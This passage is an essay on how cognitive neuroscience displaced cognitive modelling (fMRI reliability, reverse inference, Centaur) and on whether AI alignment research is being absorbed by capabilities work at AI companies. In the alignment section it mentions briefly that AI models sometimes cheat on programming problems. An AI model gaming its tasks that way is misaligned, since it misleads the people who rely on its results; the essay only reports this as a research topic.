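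The best early example came from research on vision. Researchers trained deep neural networks, which pass signals through many layers of simple units, to name the objects in photographs. They then showed the same photographs to the networks and to people or monkeys. Because the units in a network don't correspond to particular neurons or voxels, one common method compares how much the responses to each pair of pictures differ. Suppose the brain's responses to a cat and a dog differ by 1 unit, those to a cat and a car by 5, and those to a dog and a car by 4. A network layer with differences of 2, 10 and 8 has the same pattern at twice the scale, so it groups the pictures in the same way.

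By this kind of measure, early layers of the networks resembled the first stages of the visual cortex, and later layers resembled the inferotemporal cortex, which helps people and monkeys recognise objects. Networks that engineers had optimised for naming objects also explained the inferotemporal responses better than other networks did, although they had not been fitted to brain data. But the networks learned from huge numbers of labelled photographs, which no infant receives. Kriegeskorte and Douglas therefore accepted them as models of seeing but not of how children learn to see.

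Speakers at the first conference raised other doubts. Naselaris and colleagues reported that nobody could say whether one layer of a network should correspond to a whole area of cortex or to a branch of a single neuron. Some speakers thought the tasks in psychology and neuroscience experiments were so simple that a trivial program could solve them, while others thought the tasks in AI were too narrow.

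The CCN conference scheduled its ninth annual meeting for 3–6 August 2026 at New York University, with topics ranging from brain connectivity to the inner workings of neural networks. It also invited models at the "cognitive" level, so contributors did not need brain data.

### Centaur and its critics

In July 2025, *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues) introduced Centaur, a model meant to predict what people will do in almost any psychology experiment that can be written out in words. The team took Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, and trained it further on transcripts of 160 experiments in which about 60,000 people had made more than 10 million choices. The extra training took about five days on a single graphics processor and used no brain data.

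Binz and colleagues held back a tenth of the participants from each experiment and tested how well Centaur predicted their choices. It beat established cognitive models in all but one of the experiments they compared. The average scores imply that Centaur typically gave a probability of about 64 per cent to the choice a person actually made, against 57 per cent for the cognitive models and 56 per cent for Llama without the extra training. Centaur also did well on some experiments outside its training data, including a familiar task with a new cover story about magic carpets. Its internal activity predicted fMRI scans of 94 people doing a decision task better than Llama's did.

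The cognitive models were at a disadvantage in these comparisons because psychologists normally fit such models to each person, whereas Binz and colleagues fitted one set of values to everybody. Namazova and colleagues pointed this out, but their main objection was that predicting someone's next choice is different from behaving like that person. In one of their tasks, the better of two options becomes the worse one halfway through. A trivial model that always predicts that people will repeat their last choice will be right on most trials, since people switch only occasionally, but it may never switch when it generates the choices itself.

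They therefore let Centaur play by itself, feeding its own choices back to it. In some runs it never changed option after the reversal. Llama, which had been worse at predicting choices, switched in a more lifelike way. The comparison data for this task came from a simulated Rescorla–Wagner learner, so the exact size of the gap is weak evidence about people, but a run that never adapts would be unusual for a human player. Centaur also made far more errors than people in a card-sorting test that was not part of its training, in which the rule changes without warning.

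The two teams disagree most directly about the horizon task, in which people explore more when they have more choices left. Binz and colleagues found that when Centaur played this task, it earned about as much as people did and explored to a similar degree. Namazova and colleagues found that it did not explore more when it had more choices left, and did not improve over the trials as people do. Both teams could be right about what they measured, because two players can earn similar scores with quite different sequences of choices.

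Other critics would object even if Centaur behaved exactly like a person. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls Centaur a model of behaviour without cognition, because it proposes no mental mechanisms and the same method could probably fit any data with statistical regularities. Binz and colleagues had shown that Centaur was much worse at predicting an artificial player (35 per cent correct) than a human one (64 per cent). The trained model is therefore specific to people, but the method could presumably have learned the artificial player from different transcripts, so the result doesn't answer the criticism of the method.

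*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues that two systems can perform the same function with entirely different mechanisms, so researchers should also compare how they are built. Functionalists used the same point to defend leaving the brain aside, but here it counts against drawing conclusions about the mind from behaviour alone. Reaction times, errors under strain and brain data could help show whether Centaur reaches its answers as people do. Its match with fMRI data is a start, but a match between patterns of activity doesn't identify the steps that lead to an answer.

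Centaur may be more useful as a tool for building theories than as a theory itself. In one case study, Binz and colleagues looked at how people choose between two products that four experts, some more reliable than others, have rated as good or bad. An AI model, DeepSeek-R1, suggested a rule: pick the product with more good ratings, and use the most reliable expert to break a tie. The rule fitted people's choices better than the older theories did, but much worse than Centaur did. The team then examined the choices that Centaur had predicted and the rule had missed, and found that people had followed a more reliable expert against the majority. Replacing the strict rule with a weighted average of the two strategies produced a model that fitted as well as Centaur and that a psychologist could still understand. The team describes turning Centaur into a unified theory of cognition as the next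 step.

### Where the modelling went

The main evidence for displacement is Shallice's count and the 1990s separation that Kriegeskorte and Douglas describe. Together they make it likely that early brain-imaging papers contained few explicit models of mental processes. They don't show that the people who built such models stopped, or that journals stopped publishing them.

There is better evidence that some modelling moved into neuroscience. ACT-R researchers added brain scans to a theory they had built from behaviour, and prediction errors became a standard tool for analysing scans. Funding and jobs were available to theorists willing to work on the brain. According to Wang and colleagues, the Sloan Foundation began supporting centres for theoretical neuroscience in the early 1990s. Columbia, New York University and Stanford later each hired five or six theorists. NSF and NIH also created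 a joint programme whose applications typically require a theorist and an experimentalist to work together.

Many of those theorists had never been psychologists. Wang and colleagues wrote that the field needed to attract young people from physics, mathematics, engineering and computer science. The report that guided the BRAIN Initiative listed those four fields and statistics as the partners experimenters needed, but not psychology. Much of the growth in the number of computational neuroscientists therefore probably came from new recruits rather than cognitive modellers switching fields. That growth could still have hurt cognitive modelling if universities gave the newcomers posts that would otherwise have gone to psychologists, but Wang and colleagues do not report which departments the posts came from.

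The best-supported reading is that modelling from behaviour also continued alongside neuroscience. Bayesian modellers built a large body of theory mostly without brain imaging. For Centaur's main test, Binz and colleagues could draw on 14 existing cognitive and statistical models that covered most of the 160 experiments, which suggests that psychologists had kept stating theories precisely enough to calculate with. However, those experiments mainly concern learning and decision-making, where models were already common. Research on emotion or social life might have far fewer models, and nobody has yet repeated Shallice's count in the same journals over time.

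## Whether neural methods won on their merits

In 2006 Max Coltheart, an Australian psychologist who built models of reading, claimed that no brain-imaging study had yet helped anyone choose between two theories of the mind. He invited researchers who disagreed to name one. Several tried in a special issue of the journal *Cortex*, and he rejected each of their examples. Psychology departments had been hiring neuroscientists for years by then, so it mattered whether he was right.

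### Coltheart's challenge and Henson's reply

Roskies (2009), in *Brain-Mind and Structure-Function Relationships*, set out Coltheart's rules. A challenger had to begin with two theories stated purely in terms of mental processes. One theory had to predict some pattern of brain activity, the other had to predict its absence, and a study had to show which prediction was right. The data only had to favor one theory, not prove it.

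Smith and Jonides seemed to have an example, since remembering words and remembering locations activated different parts of the brain in their scans. One might expect this if people have a separate store for each, like the loop and the sketchpad in Baddeley and Hitch's model. Coltheart accepted that there were two brain systems but regarded this as a fact about the brain. The theory of separate stores made no claims about the brain, so it would not have been refuted if both tasks had activated the same areas. Page (2006) agreed with him in *What can't functional neuroimaging tell the cognitive psychologist?*, arguing that cognitive theories often make no necessary prediction about brain activity.

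Roskies replied that Coltheart had made his challenge impossible to meet. A theory that describes only mental functions and their inputs and outputs cannot predict where a scanner will find activity. A scan can bear on such a theory only with a linking assumption, for example that different functions usually depend on different areas. Coltheart had said he accepted such an assumption, and with it the scans do support separate stores for words and locations. His remaining objection was that nobody had proposed a single store for both. That objection is fair, because refuting a theory without supporters does little for a debate, and psychologists had already separated the two stores with behavioural experiments.

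Henson (2006), who worked at the Cambridge unit that Broadbent and Baddeley had once directed, thought Coltheart held brain data to a standard that behavioural data could not meet either. In his view, a single experiment rarely refutes a theory. Theories compete by gathering support, rather as in natural selection, and brain scans can add to that support just as reaction times can.

To show this, he went through two debates that Coltheart thought behavioural evidence had settled. One was whether people must know the meaning of an irregular word, such as "yacht", to read it aloud. Coltheart cited four patients who had lost word meanings but still read such words correctly. Henson answered with data from 48 patients who had semantic dementia, a disease that erodes knowledge of meanings. The worse their understanding, the worse they read irregular words. A few read normally at first, but their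 reading also failed as the disease advanced.

Henson's disputed example was a memory experiment he and his colleagues published in 1999. People in a scanner judged whether they recognised words. They answered "remember" if they could recall seeing the word earlier, and "know" if it only felt familiar. Some psychologists think these answers come from two memory processes, recollection and familiarity. Others think memories differ only in strength, and that people say "remember" when a memory passes a high threshold and "know" when it passes only a lower one. Psychologists had struggled to decide between the theories with behavioural experiments, because a single scale of memory strength with adjustable thresholds can reproduce most of the results.

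The scans showed more activity in the left parietal cortex for "remember" answers and more in the right prefrontal cortex for "know" answers. If the answers differed only in the strength of the memory, one would expect the same regions to be active to different degrees. Henson therefore thought the scans were evidence for two processes.

Coltheart pointed out that the same team had offered another explanation in 2000. The parietal area might track the strength of a memory, while the prefrontal area checks doubtful cases, which are more common among "know" answers. That would produce the same pattern with only one memory process. Henson replied that this was a new theory, which still had two processes even if only one was specific to memory. Later scanning experiments that controlled for decision-making had also linked familiarity and recollection to different areas.

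Tim Shallice, a co-author of both experiments, wrote in 2009 that brain imaging had not given the distinction between familiarity and recollection much support, and that the behavioural case for it had also weakened. Even so, the example roughly meets Coltheart's modest standard. The scans did not end the debate, but they made the simplest single-process theory less plausible, because its supporters had to add a checking stage to explain the results.

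Henson (2006) called this kind of reasoning "forward inference". A researcher compares two tasks that use the same mental processes according to one theory and different ones according to another. If the patterns of brain activity differ in kind, the second theory gains support, though both theories may be wrong. *Brain Imaging, Forward Inference, and Theories of Reasoning* notes that almost any difference can support the second theory, while the first has to rely on finding none.

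The argument continued for years. In *How Can Functional Neuroimaging Inform Cognitive Theories?* (2013), Coltheart warned against the "consistency fallacy" of treating a scan that fits a theory as support for it, even though no possible result would have counted against it. Mather, Cacioppo and Kanwisher replied in *How fMRI Can Inform Cognitive Theories* (2013) with four kinds of question that fMRI could help answer, including which mental functions have their own brain region.

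### From an active region back to a mental process

Many imaging papers reason in the opposite direction, by reverse inference. If earlier studies found a region active during some mental process, the researchers take activity in that region as a sign of the process. Poldrack, in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (2006), described a team that compared rats' brain activity while they suckled their pups and while they received cocaine. The striatum, an area associated with reward, was more active during suckling, so the team concluded that "pup suckling is more rewarding than cocaine". Poldrack found such reasoning in nearly every imaging paper, including his own.

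The conclusion does not follow logically, because the region may be active for other reasons, but it can still be more or less probable. Bayes' rule gives the probability:

P(process | active) = P(active | process) × P(process) ÷ [P(active | process) × P(process) + P(active | no process) × P(no process)]

Here P(process) is the prior, meaning how likely the process seemed before the scan. Suppose a region is active in 60 per cent of studies that involve the process and 30 per cent of those that do not. If the prior is even, the result is

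(0.6 × 0.5) ÷ (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.30 ÷ 0.45 ≈ 0.67

The scan raises the researcher's confidence from 50 to 67 per cent, which leaves a one in three chance of being wrong. With a prior of 10 per cent, the same scan would raise it to only 18 per cent. Researchers tend to use reverse inference to explain unexpected activity, and in those cases the prior is usually low.

Poldrack estimated real figures from a database of 3,222 experimental comparisons in 749 published papers. He chose a cube 20 millimetres wide in Broca's area, a part of the left frontal lobe known for its role in language.

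| | Comparisons involving language | Other comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Region active | 166 | 199 |
| Region not active | 703 | 2,154 |
| Share active | 19.1% | 8.5% |

Activity in Broca's area raises an even prior to 69 per cent, which changes the odds from 1 to 1 to about 2.3 to 1. By a common convention in Bayesian statistics, anything below a threefold change is weak evidence. Finding no activity is even less informative, because it would lower an even prior only to about 47 per cent. Activity was more informative in smaller regions. It changed the odds 4.5-fold in a cube 4 millimetres wide, but only 1.7-fold in one 40 millimetres wide. However, researchers often name areas as large as Broca's, which has about the volume of a 28-millimetre cube.

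The database also sorted studies into categories such as "language" and "attention", which are too broad for a psychologist who wants to know whether people were silently rehearsing sounds or thinking about meanings. Poldrack thought producing finer categories would probably take a consortium of cognitive scientists, so imaging researchers needed better-organised psychology before they could interpret their results.

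He suggested using behavioural evidence to raise the prior, and gave research on moral dilemmas as an example. Joshua Greene and colleagues had concluded from brain activity that dilemmas such as whether to push someone off a bridge to save others engage emotion. They also found that people took longer to approve of such acts than to reject them, which fits an emotional conflict. Nearly twenty years later, *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* (2025) maintained that this research still suffered from the problems of reverse inference, because the brain regions involved serve many functions.

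*Atlases of cognition with large-scale human brain mapping* describes another remedy, which is to train a computer program on scans from many studies until it can tell from the pattern of activity what people were doing. This reduces the danger of mistaking an area that is active in many tasks for a specialised one. But the brain may not use the information that a researcher can extract. *Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?* (de-Wit, Alexander and colleagues, 2016) compares the problem to a thermostat, in which the current in the wire carries information about temperature only if the heater responds to it. A program can work out from activity in the visual cortex which way the lines in a picture slope, but that does not show that other parts of the brain use the same pattern.

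### Fodor's carburettor

The philosopher Jerry Fodor had doubted the value of such maps since at least 1999. He agreed that it matters whether the brain performs different mental functions in different places, since that bears on whether thinking is one general ability or many special ones, but he did not see why their locations should matter. He wrote in the London Review of Books that to understand an engine one has to know that the carburettor mixes air with the petrol, but asked why one would need to know where it is, except to take it out.

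Fodor also worried about the cost. Public money for science is limited, so money spent on scanners was probably lost to other psychology, as were graduate students who went into imaging. "Maybe the availability of the new technology is running the science," he wrote. He recalled asking researchers over dinner at an imaging centre how they chose their tasks, and getting the impression that they did not much care. One dinner is weak evidence, but the worry is reasonable because departments are under pressure to keep their scanners in use.

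Readers wrote to the London Review of Books to object to Fodor's argument. Graham Kemp of the University of Liverpool pointed out that it would help to discover that the carburettor is connected to the engine's inlet. Benjamin Martin Bly, Fodor's colleague at Rutgers University, quoted an earlier article in which Fodor had complained that nobody knew which brain structures our cognitive capacities depend on. Fodor replied that investigating how the mind depends on the brain was quite different from mapping which parts of the brain light up when people think about teapots. He compared researchers who did such mapping to a scientist with a camera but no hypothesis.

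That reply is compatible with much of what Henson wanted to do. Forward inference requires only that two patterns of brain activity differ, so it addresses the question about localisation that Fodor accepted as important. Reverse inference requires knowing what each brain region does, and Poldrack found the evidence for that weak.

Boone and Piccinini make a broader case for studying the brain. They think cognition depends on mechanisms at many levels, and that the parts of a mechanism and their organisation explain what the whole can do. To explain a memory, researchers have to identify a change in certain molecules and also show how the molecules affect neurons, how the neurons affect circuits and larger systems, and how those systems produce behaviour in a body and its surroundings. On this view, a psychologist's box-and-arrow diagram and a description of the molecules alone are both incomplete,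 and no single level is the proper place to study cognition.

This answers Fodor's carburettor analogy, because how an engine's parts are arranged and connected helps to explain how it runs. But it applies to a better kind of science than most researchers were practising. Petrovich and Viola (2022), in *The "cognitive neuroscience revolution" is not a (Kuhnian) revolution*, note that most neuroscientific studies only compare the brain activity that accompanies different mental processes. They describe explanation by mechanisms as more of an ideal among philosophers than standard practice.

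Petrovich and Viola also doubted that there was a revolution in Thomas Kuhn's sense, in which scientists abandon one framework for another so different that the two sides can hardly communicate. Such a revolution should have led neuroscientists and psychologists to largely stop citing each other, but Petrovich and Viola concluded from citation patterns that this had not happened. They worried that talk of a revolution would encourage young neuroscientists to ignore the older psychology and repeat its work.

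### How far researchers could trust the scans

*Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition* (Vul, Harris and colleagues, 2009) was the first paper to attract wide attention by questioning whether fMRI results hold up. Some prominent studies had reported correlations above 0.8 between a person's brain activity and, for example, a score on a personality test. Vul and colleagues argued that these correlations were implausibly high because neither measure is reliable enough to produce them. Two measures with reliabilities *r*₁ and *r*₂ can be expected to correlate at most √(*r*₁ × *r*₂), even if the things they measure are perfectly related. With a reliability of 0.8 for the test and a generous 0.7 for the scan, the ceiling is about 0.75.

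They then surveyed researchers about how they had calculated the results in 55 articles. More than half had correlated the personality score with every voxel separately, picked the voxels that passed a threshold, and reported the average correlation in those voxels. This guarantees a high average. In a study of 16 people, chance alone produces a correlation above 0.8 about once in 10,000 tests. If a researcher tests 100,000 independent voxels with no true correlation, about ten will pass a threshold of 0.8, and their average must also be above 0.8. Researchers can avoid this by choosing the voxels using one set of data and measuring the correlation in another.

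Imaging researchers objected strongly. *Correlations in Social Neuroscience Aren't Voodoo* (2009) argued that searching the whole brain for correlations was a valid way to find regions, and that the survey's questions could not show whether anyone had made a mistake. Nichols and Poline (2009), in *Commentary on Vul et al.*, complained that the article wrongly cast suspicion on sound statistical methods and repeated points that specialists already knew. These replies defend the claim that a correlation exists somewhere, but they do much less to defend its reported size. A psychologist who wants to predict behaviour from a scan needs to know how large the correlation is.

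Katherine Button and colleagues raised a different problem, low statistical power, in *Power failure* (2013). A study's power is its chance of detecting an effect that really exists. They estimated a median power of 21 per cent across 730 neuroscience studies from 49 meta-analyses, and 8 per cent across a separate set of 461 brain-imaging studies.

Low power also makes positive results less trustworthy. Suppose researchers test 100 hypotheses, of which 20 are true, and accept a 5 per cent risk of a false positive. They can expect about four false positives from the other 80. With 80 per cent power they will also find 16 of the true effects, so four in five of their discoveries will be real. With 20 per cent power they will find only four of the true effects, so half of their discoveries will be real. With 8 per cent power, fewer than a third of their discoveries will be real.

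The 8 per cent figure came from studies of brain volume, mostly in psychiatric patients, so it does not apply directly to scans of people doing tasks. Camilla Nord and colleagues reanalysed the 730 studies in 2017 and found that statistical power ranged from very low in some groups of studies to ample in others, so a single median for the whole of neuroscience was misleading.

Anders Eklund, Thomas Nichols and Hans Knutsson tested the field's statistical software in *Cluster failure* (2016). Nichols had defended the field's statistics against Vul seven years earlier. They took scans of 499 healthy people at rest and analysed them as if the people had been doing a task. In about three million analyses, they divided people into random groups and looked for differences. The groups had no real differences, so a method with a 5 per cent error rate should have reported one in 5 per cent of analyses.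 Methods that look for clumps of active voxels sometimes reported one in as many as 70 per cent.

The article first suggested that some 40,000 studies might be invalid. That sentence was later corrected, and Nichols estimated that about 3,500 papers had used the most vulnerable settings. The problem was much smaller when researchers set a strict threshold for individual voxels before looking for clumps, and in 2019 Guillaume Flandin and Karl Friston argued that the standard method works properly when used that way. Methods that test each voxel separately had always controlled false positives.

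Researchers can also reach different conclusions from the same scans. Rotem Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues (2020) gave 70 teams the data from 108 people who had decided whether to accept gambles, and asked them to test nine hypotheses about brain activity. No two teams analysed the data in the same way. For one hypothesis, 84 per cent of the teams reported a significant result, and for three others almost none did. For the remaining five, between 21 and 37 per cent did, so what a reader learned would have depended heavily on which team published. The teams' brain maps were more alike than their conclusions. Much of the disagreement arose when teams turned their maps into yes-or-no answers, and combining the maps produced more consistent results.

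Scott Marek and colleagues (2022) re-examined correlations between brains and behaviour in three datasets covering about 50,000 people. The median correlation between a brain measure and a measure of behaviour or mental health was 0.01. Only the top 1 per cent exceeded 0.06, and the largest that replicated in a second sample was 0.16. The typical study of this kind had about 25 participants.

The table shows how far short that falls. It gives the number of people needed, by a standard formula, for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation in a single test at the usual 5 per cent level.

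| True correlation | People needed |
|---|---|
| 0.80 (like those Vul and colleagues questioned) | 10 |
| 0.16 (the largest that Marek and colleagues could repeat) | about 300 |
| 0.06 (the edge of their top 1 per cent) | about 2,200 |
| 0.01 (their median) | about 78,000 |

Half-hour scans of 2,200 people would cost more than $900,000 in scanner fees at the St. Louis rate. A psychologist who believed the early reports could reasonably have thought ten or twenty people were enough.

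Tamas Spisak and colleagues replied in 2023 that predictions based on patterns across the whole brain can hold up with a few hundred people or fewer, at least for some traits. By 2025 part of the discussion had moved on to how long to scan each person, the source of the 30-minute figure mentioned earlier. Not every scanning study needs a large sample. A researcher who compares two tasks within the same people, as Petersen and Posner did, is usually looking for a much larger effect, and thirty volunteers may be enough.

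The damage was therefore worst in studies of how people differ, which are common in research on personality and mental illness. Haslam and colleagues found that neuroscience vocabulary had spread fastest in social and clinical journals, so the brain measures may have been weakest in some of the branches of psychology adopting them most quickly.

Behavioural psychology had a reliability problem of its own. In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration repeated 100 published psychology studies, most of them behavioural. While 97 per cent of the original studies had reported a significant result, only 36 per cent of the repetitions did. The repetitions produced significant results for about half of the cognitive psychology studies and a quarter of the social psychology studies. Psychologists who moved to neural methods were therefore not giving up a sound method for an unsound one, although doubtful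 behavioural experiments were much cheaper to repeat.

Most of these weaknesses became widely known after the founding of the McDonnell-Pew centres, the first changes of department names and the reorganisation of NIMH. A record of superior reliability cannot have persuaded universities and funders to back brain imaging, because nobody had yet checked how reliable it was.

### Shallice's social explanation

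In the article where he counted models, Shallice also tried to explain why cognitive theory was losing influence. He divided the study of the mind into a biomedical strand, which grew out of anatomy and physiology, and a cognitive strand, which grew out of philosophy, logic and engineering. He considered three intellectual reasons why the biomedical strand might have become more influential, and rejected all of them.

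Shallice thought later evidence had supported the cognitive theories, so refutation could not explain why psychologists moved away from them, as it could for behaviourism in the 1950s and 1960s. Baddeley and Hitch's model of working memory, the idea that reading uses several routes and a well-known model of face recognition had all come from experiments and from studies of patients with brain damage, and brain imaging had generally supported them. Coltheart would deny that imaging could support such theories, but if he is right, it could not have refuted them either.

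Shallice argued that the old style of theory was compatible with imaging, and that imaging researchers depended on it. To design a comparison, they had to break a task down into stages. The "function" they assigned to a brain region was little more than the label on a box in a cognitive psychologist's model.

Shallice thought it was much too early to expect models from neuroscience to replace cognitive theory. He could find only a few whose units stood for real types of neuron in particular parts of the brain. Cognitive researchers had built most of the connectionist networks, which many brain researchers thought were not biological enough to trust.

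Shallice's explanation was mainly social. Medicine and biology had money, prestige and seats on the bodies that award grants. An imaging team needed experts from several disciplines, few of whom had learned any cognitive psychology. It also needed publications in leading journals to get funding for its next study. Scans were expensive and analysis was slow, so teams were under strong pressure to publish whatever they found. Shallice described the typical result as a paper "one experiment deep" that gave an intuitive interpretation of every active area. A good paper in cognitive psychology, by contrast, reported a series of experiments, each addressing a possible objection to the previous ones.

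He gave no count of experiments per paper, and he acknowledged that well-designed imaging studies were becoming more common. But other researchers made a similar observation in *On the Relationship Between fMRI and Theories of Cognition*. They wrote that fMRI experiments can advance theory if they are designed to test one, and that many are not.

Shallice also blamed cognitive scientists. Psychologists had traditionally become famous by proposing a new framework and belittling the old one. They argued over grammar, over how children learn the past tense, and over whether imaging was relevant at all, but seldom agreed on what they had established. Neurologists who wanted to use their results therefore lacked a settled body of knowledge.

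Working memory was Shallice's main example. Baddeley and Hitch had produced a simple model that could be used with healthy people, patients and brain scans. Twenty-five years later, Akira Miyake and Priti Shah invited the leading theorists to contribute to a book and tried to write a definition that would satisfy them all. Their definition is five sentences and about 130 words long, and includes the claims that working memory is not a "box" and that its limits may have several causes. Shallice asked which version neighbouring disciplines would adopt more easily. The longer definition may be more accurate, but a radiologist planning a scan could do much more with the simple model's loop, which holds speech sounds for two seconds.

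This is the most useful part of Shallice's explanation because it does not depend on anyone's bias towards the brain. It also relates to Poldrack's complaint about broad categories. If psychologists could not agree on a list of mental processes, imaging researchers had to improvise one, and Shallice thought many relied on vague everyday ideas about the mind.

Last, and more speculatively, he wondered whether the decline of socialism and the rise of a competitive, individualist society had made scientists more inclined to reduce the mind to its parts. He admitted that it was possibly too early to say, and gave no evidence that the link was more than a coincidence. He also thought that colourful brain images made reductionism more appealing, but the experiments described earlier found that such images had only small effects.

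### Was the change warranted?

Piccinini thinks the intellectual reasons for moving into cognitive neuroscience were good enough. In *Towards a Multilevel, Mechanistic, Computational, Representational Explanation of Cognition*, on The Brains Blog, he called the move "both principled and warranted". He argued that mental processes in people and animals are processes in a nervous system, so there is no good way to investigate them without considering data about that system.

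About sixteen years after the *Cortex* debate, Coltheart asked in the comments for one cognitive process that neuroscience had helped people to understand. Piccinini left particular cases to the experts and said his own point was about the kind of computation that brains perform. Marco Viola suggested face recognition. Experts on certain objects seem to perceive them with some of the same brain tissue that they use for faces, which suggests that the tissue may be partly for expertise. However, electrical stimulation of the brain has made people see faces on a plain ball, which suggests that the tissue has something to do with faces in particular. Viola did not claim that these findings were conclusive, but they bear on whether the mind handles faces in a special way, a question psychologists were already asking.

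Piccinini argues that psychologists should use evidence about the brain, while Shallice argues that nobody had a good reason to stop building cognitive theories. These claims can both be true, and the disputes over imaging fit that combination better than they fit the view that neural methods won simply because of evidence or simply because of money. Brain data sometimes made one theory more likely than another, as in the research on recognition memory. They did so when researchers began with a cognitive theory, which Shallice says many imaging papers lacked.

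Piccinini's principle also leaves open how much to spend on scanners. In a passage quoted in the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Neurocognitive Mechanisms Explaining Biological Cognition*, he asks anyone who proposes a computation to show how neurons might carry it out, as far as current neuroscience allows. A theorist can do this by reading the literature on the brain and building a suitable model, without scanning anyone. The principle would have justified a great deal of new training for psychologists, but it does not explain why a purely behavioural study of habits or self-control should have become harder to fund.

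The psychologist Gregory Miller questioned the reasoning behind such priorities. In *Mistreating Psychology in the Decades of the Brain* (2010), he argued that scientists talk as if they knew how biological and psychological events cause one another, when they do not. Suppose therapy makes a patient less afraid of spiders, and a scan shows less activity in a region associated with fear. The drop in activity might have caused the change in feeling, might be the same change described in other terms, or might result from the patient's new habit of looking at spiders calmly. The scan alone cannot distinguish these possibilities, so it gives no reason to regard the biological description as more basic. Miller thought the mistake affected treatment and health policy as well as research. He did not claim to know what an adequate explanation linking biological and psychological events would look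 like, so his argument is more against overconfidence about the brain than against studying it.

Some neuroscientists reached a similar conclusion. In *Neuroscience needs behavior* (2017), John Krakauer and colleagues argued that researchers should usually analyse a behaviour carefully before they look for the circuits that produce it, much as Marr had recommended. One of their examples was the slowness of people with Parkinson's disease. Behavioural tests showed that these patients could move quickly without losing accuracy, but that they needed more attempts to produce enough fast movements, as if they were reluctant to spend the effort. A researcher who had started with the neurons would have been trying to explain why the patients could not move both quickly and accurately, when in fact they could.

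The Association for Psychological Science's *If Neuroscience Needs Behavior, What Does Behavioral Science Need?* observed that most psychologists would find it obvious that neuroscience needs behaviour, whereas neuroscientists immediately began to debate the claim. The column called on funders to provide stable support for shared behavioural data, better standard tests and long-term studies with clear hypotheses. It also criticised the BRAIN Initiative for concentrating overwhelmingly on genes, cells and circuits.

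The column also gave an example of the failure to consolidate that Shallice had described. NIMH was developing a new way to study mental disorders through basic functions such as memory, and had asked an expert panel which kinds of memory researchers should measure. The panel's list included pattern separation, the ability to tell a new object from a similar one seen before. The column's author, who studied memory, doubted that the wider field would agree on the list. Researchers had not yet established whether pattern separation was the opposite of another supposed process, pattern completion, or needed its own test.

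## Whether AI alignment could be absorbed by capabilities research

Capabilities research includes training an AI model to solve harder programming problems, while alignment research includes investigating why the model sometimes cheats on those problems and how to make it do what people intended. Plenty of work is both. For example, companies train chatbots partly by rewarding the answers people prefer, which makes the chatbots better behaved and more useful to paying customers.

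The comparison between alignment and psychology is an inference from the history of cognitive neuroscience. Alignment is a smaller field than capabilities research and needs models and computing power that the larger field controls, much as psychologists came to need scanners. In both cases, absorption can be tested by looking at people, money, methods and questions, although much of the evidence about alignment covers AI safety, a broader field that also deals with accidents and deliberate misuse.

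### Who employs the researchers

Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that about 600 full-time-equivalent people worked on technical AI safety in 2025, twice as many as in 2022, and another 500 did non-technical work, up from 100.

The number of technical researchers doubled from 300 in 2022 to 600 in 2025, but these totals include both company employees and university professors, so the field could have doubled without gaining a single independent researcher. For example, if companies had employed 100 of the researchers in 2022 and 400 in 2025, 200 would have worked elsewhere in both years.

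Interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, is one branch that clearly has researchers in both companies and universities. *Reverse engineering*, an entry in an online review of the field, estimates that 100 to 200 people are trying to work out the mechanisms of these models. It names company researchers such as Chris Olah of Anthropic and university professors such as David Bau and Yonatan Belinkov.

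Researchers can move easily between companies that build leading models and outside groups. Nick Cammarata left OpenAI and now works at Goodfire, an interpretability start-up. In November 2026, The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported that OpenAI had been discussing partnering with Goodfire or buying it, and that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. A purchase would bring Goodfire's researchers into a company that builds leading models, even if none of them changed research topic.

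Companies also support people who are not on their permanent staff. Kola Ayonrinde led a project in Anthropic's Fellows Program that improved a tool for reading out the concepts a model represents partway through its calculations. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) released the code in *Circuits Updates* for anyone to use. The programme resembles the McDonnell-Pew training awards, except that Anthropic also builds and sells the kind of system its fellows study.

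### Money, computing power and access to models

Alignment researchers outside the companies have their own funders. Early in 2025, Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, said it expected to spend about $40 million on technical safety research through a single call for proposals. That July, the British government's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for alignment research. Its backers included Anthropic and Amazon's cloud computing business, so even this money was not entirely independent of the industry.

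The companies' budgets are much larger. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* puts Google DeepMind's explicit spending in 2024 at £1.3 billion, excluding most of its costs, such as the computing power for its Gemini models. At that rate, DeepMind would spend £15 million in about four days. The £1.3 billion covers all of DeepMind's research, so it shows how much larger the neighbouring field is, not how much the company spends on safety.

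Outside researchers can do some kinds of work cheaply. For *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026), five independent researchers compared up to 22 models by sending them questions over the internet. Studying what happens inside a model, however, requires its weights, the numbers set by training. Some companies publish their models' weights, but the leading American ones keep those of their best models private. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) regretted that outsiders cannot tell whether Goodfire's methods work on such models, but expected at least some of the findings to carry over.

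Psychologists had more freedom than alignment researchers do. A department with enough money could buy a scanner, and the manufacturer had no say in which theories of memory the department tested. An alignment researcher who wants to examine the inside of a leading model usually has to work for the company that sells it or get the company's permission.

Working for the company does not guarantee access to its computers either. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to find ways of controlling AI systems more intelligent than all humans combined. It publicly promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power the company had at the time. Half a dozen people told Fortune (2024) that the team never received that much. OpenAI disbanded the team within a year amid resignations.

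Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, moved to Anthropic and kept working on alignment. He later contributed to *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to train Anthropic's model Claude to behave well. So the episode is better evidence that a company can withhold resources from alignment researchers than that those researchers then switch to capabilities.

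OpenAI created a mission alignment team in September 2024. It had a different job, promoting the company's stated aim that advanced AI should benefit everyone. Early in 2026, Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that OpenAI had closed this one too and moved its seven members to other teams. The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became the company's chief futurist.

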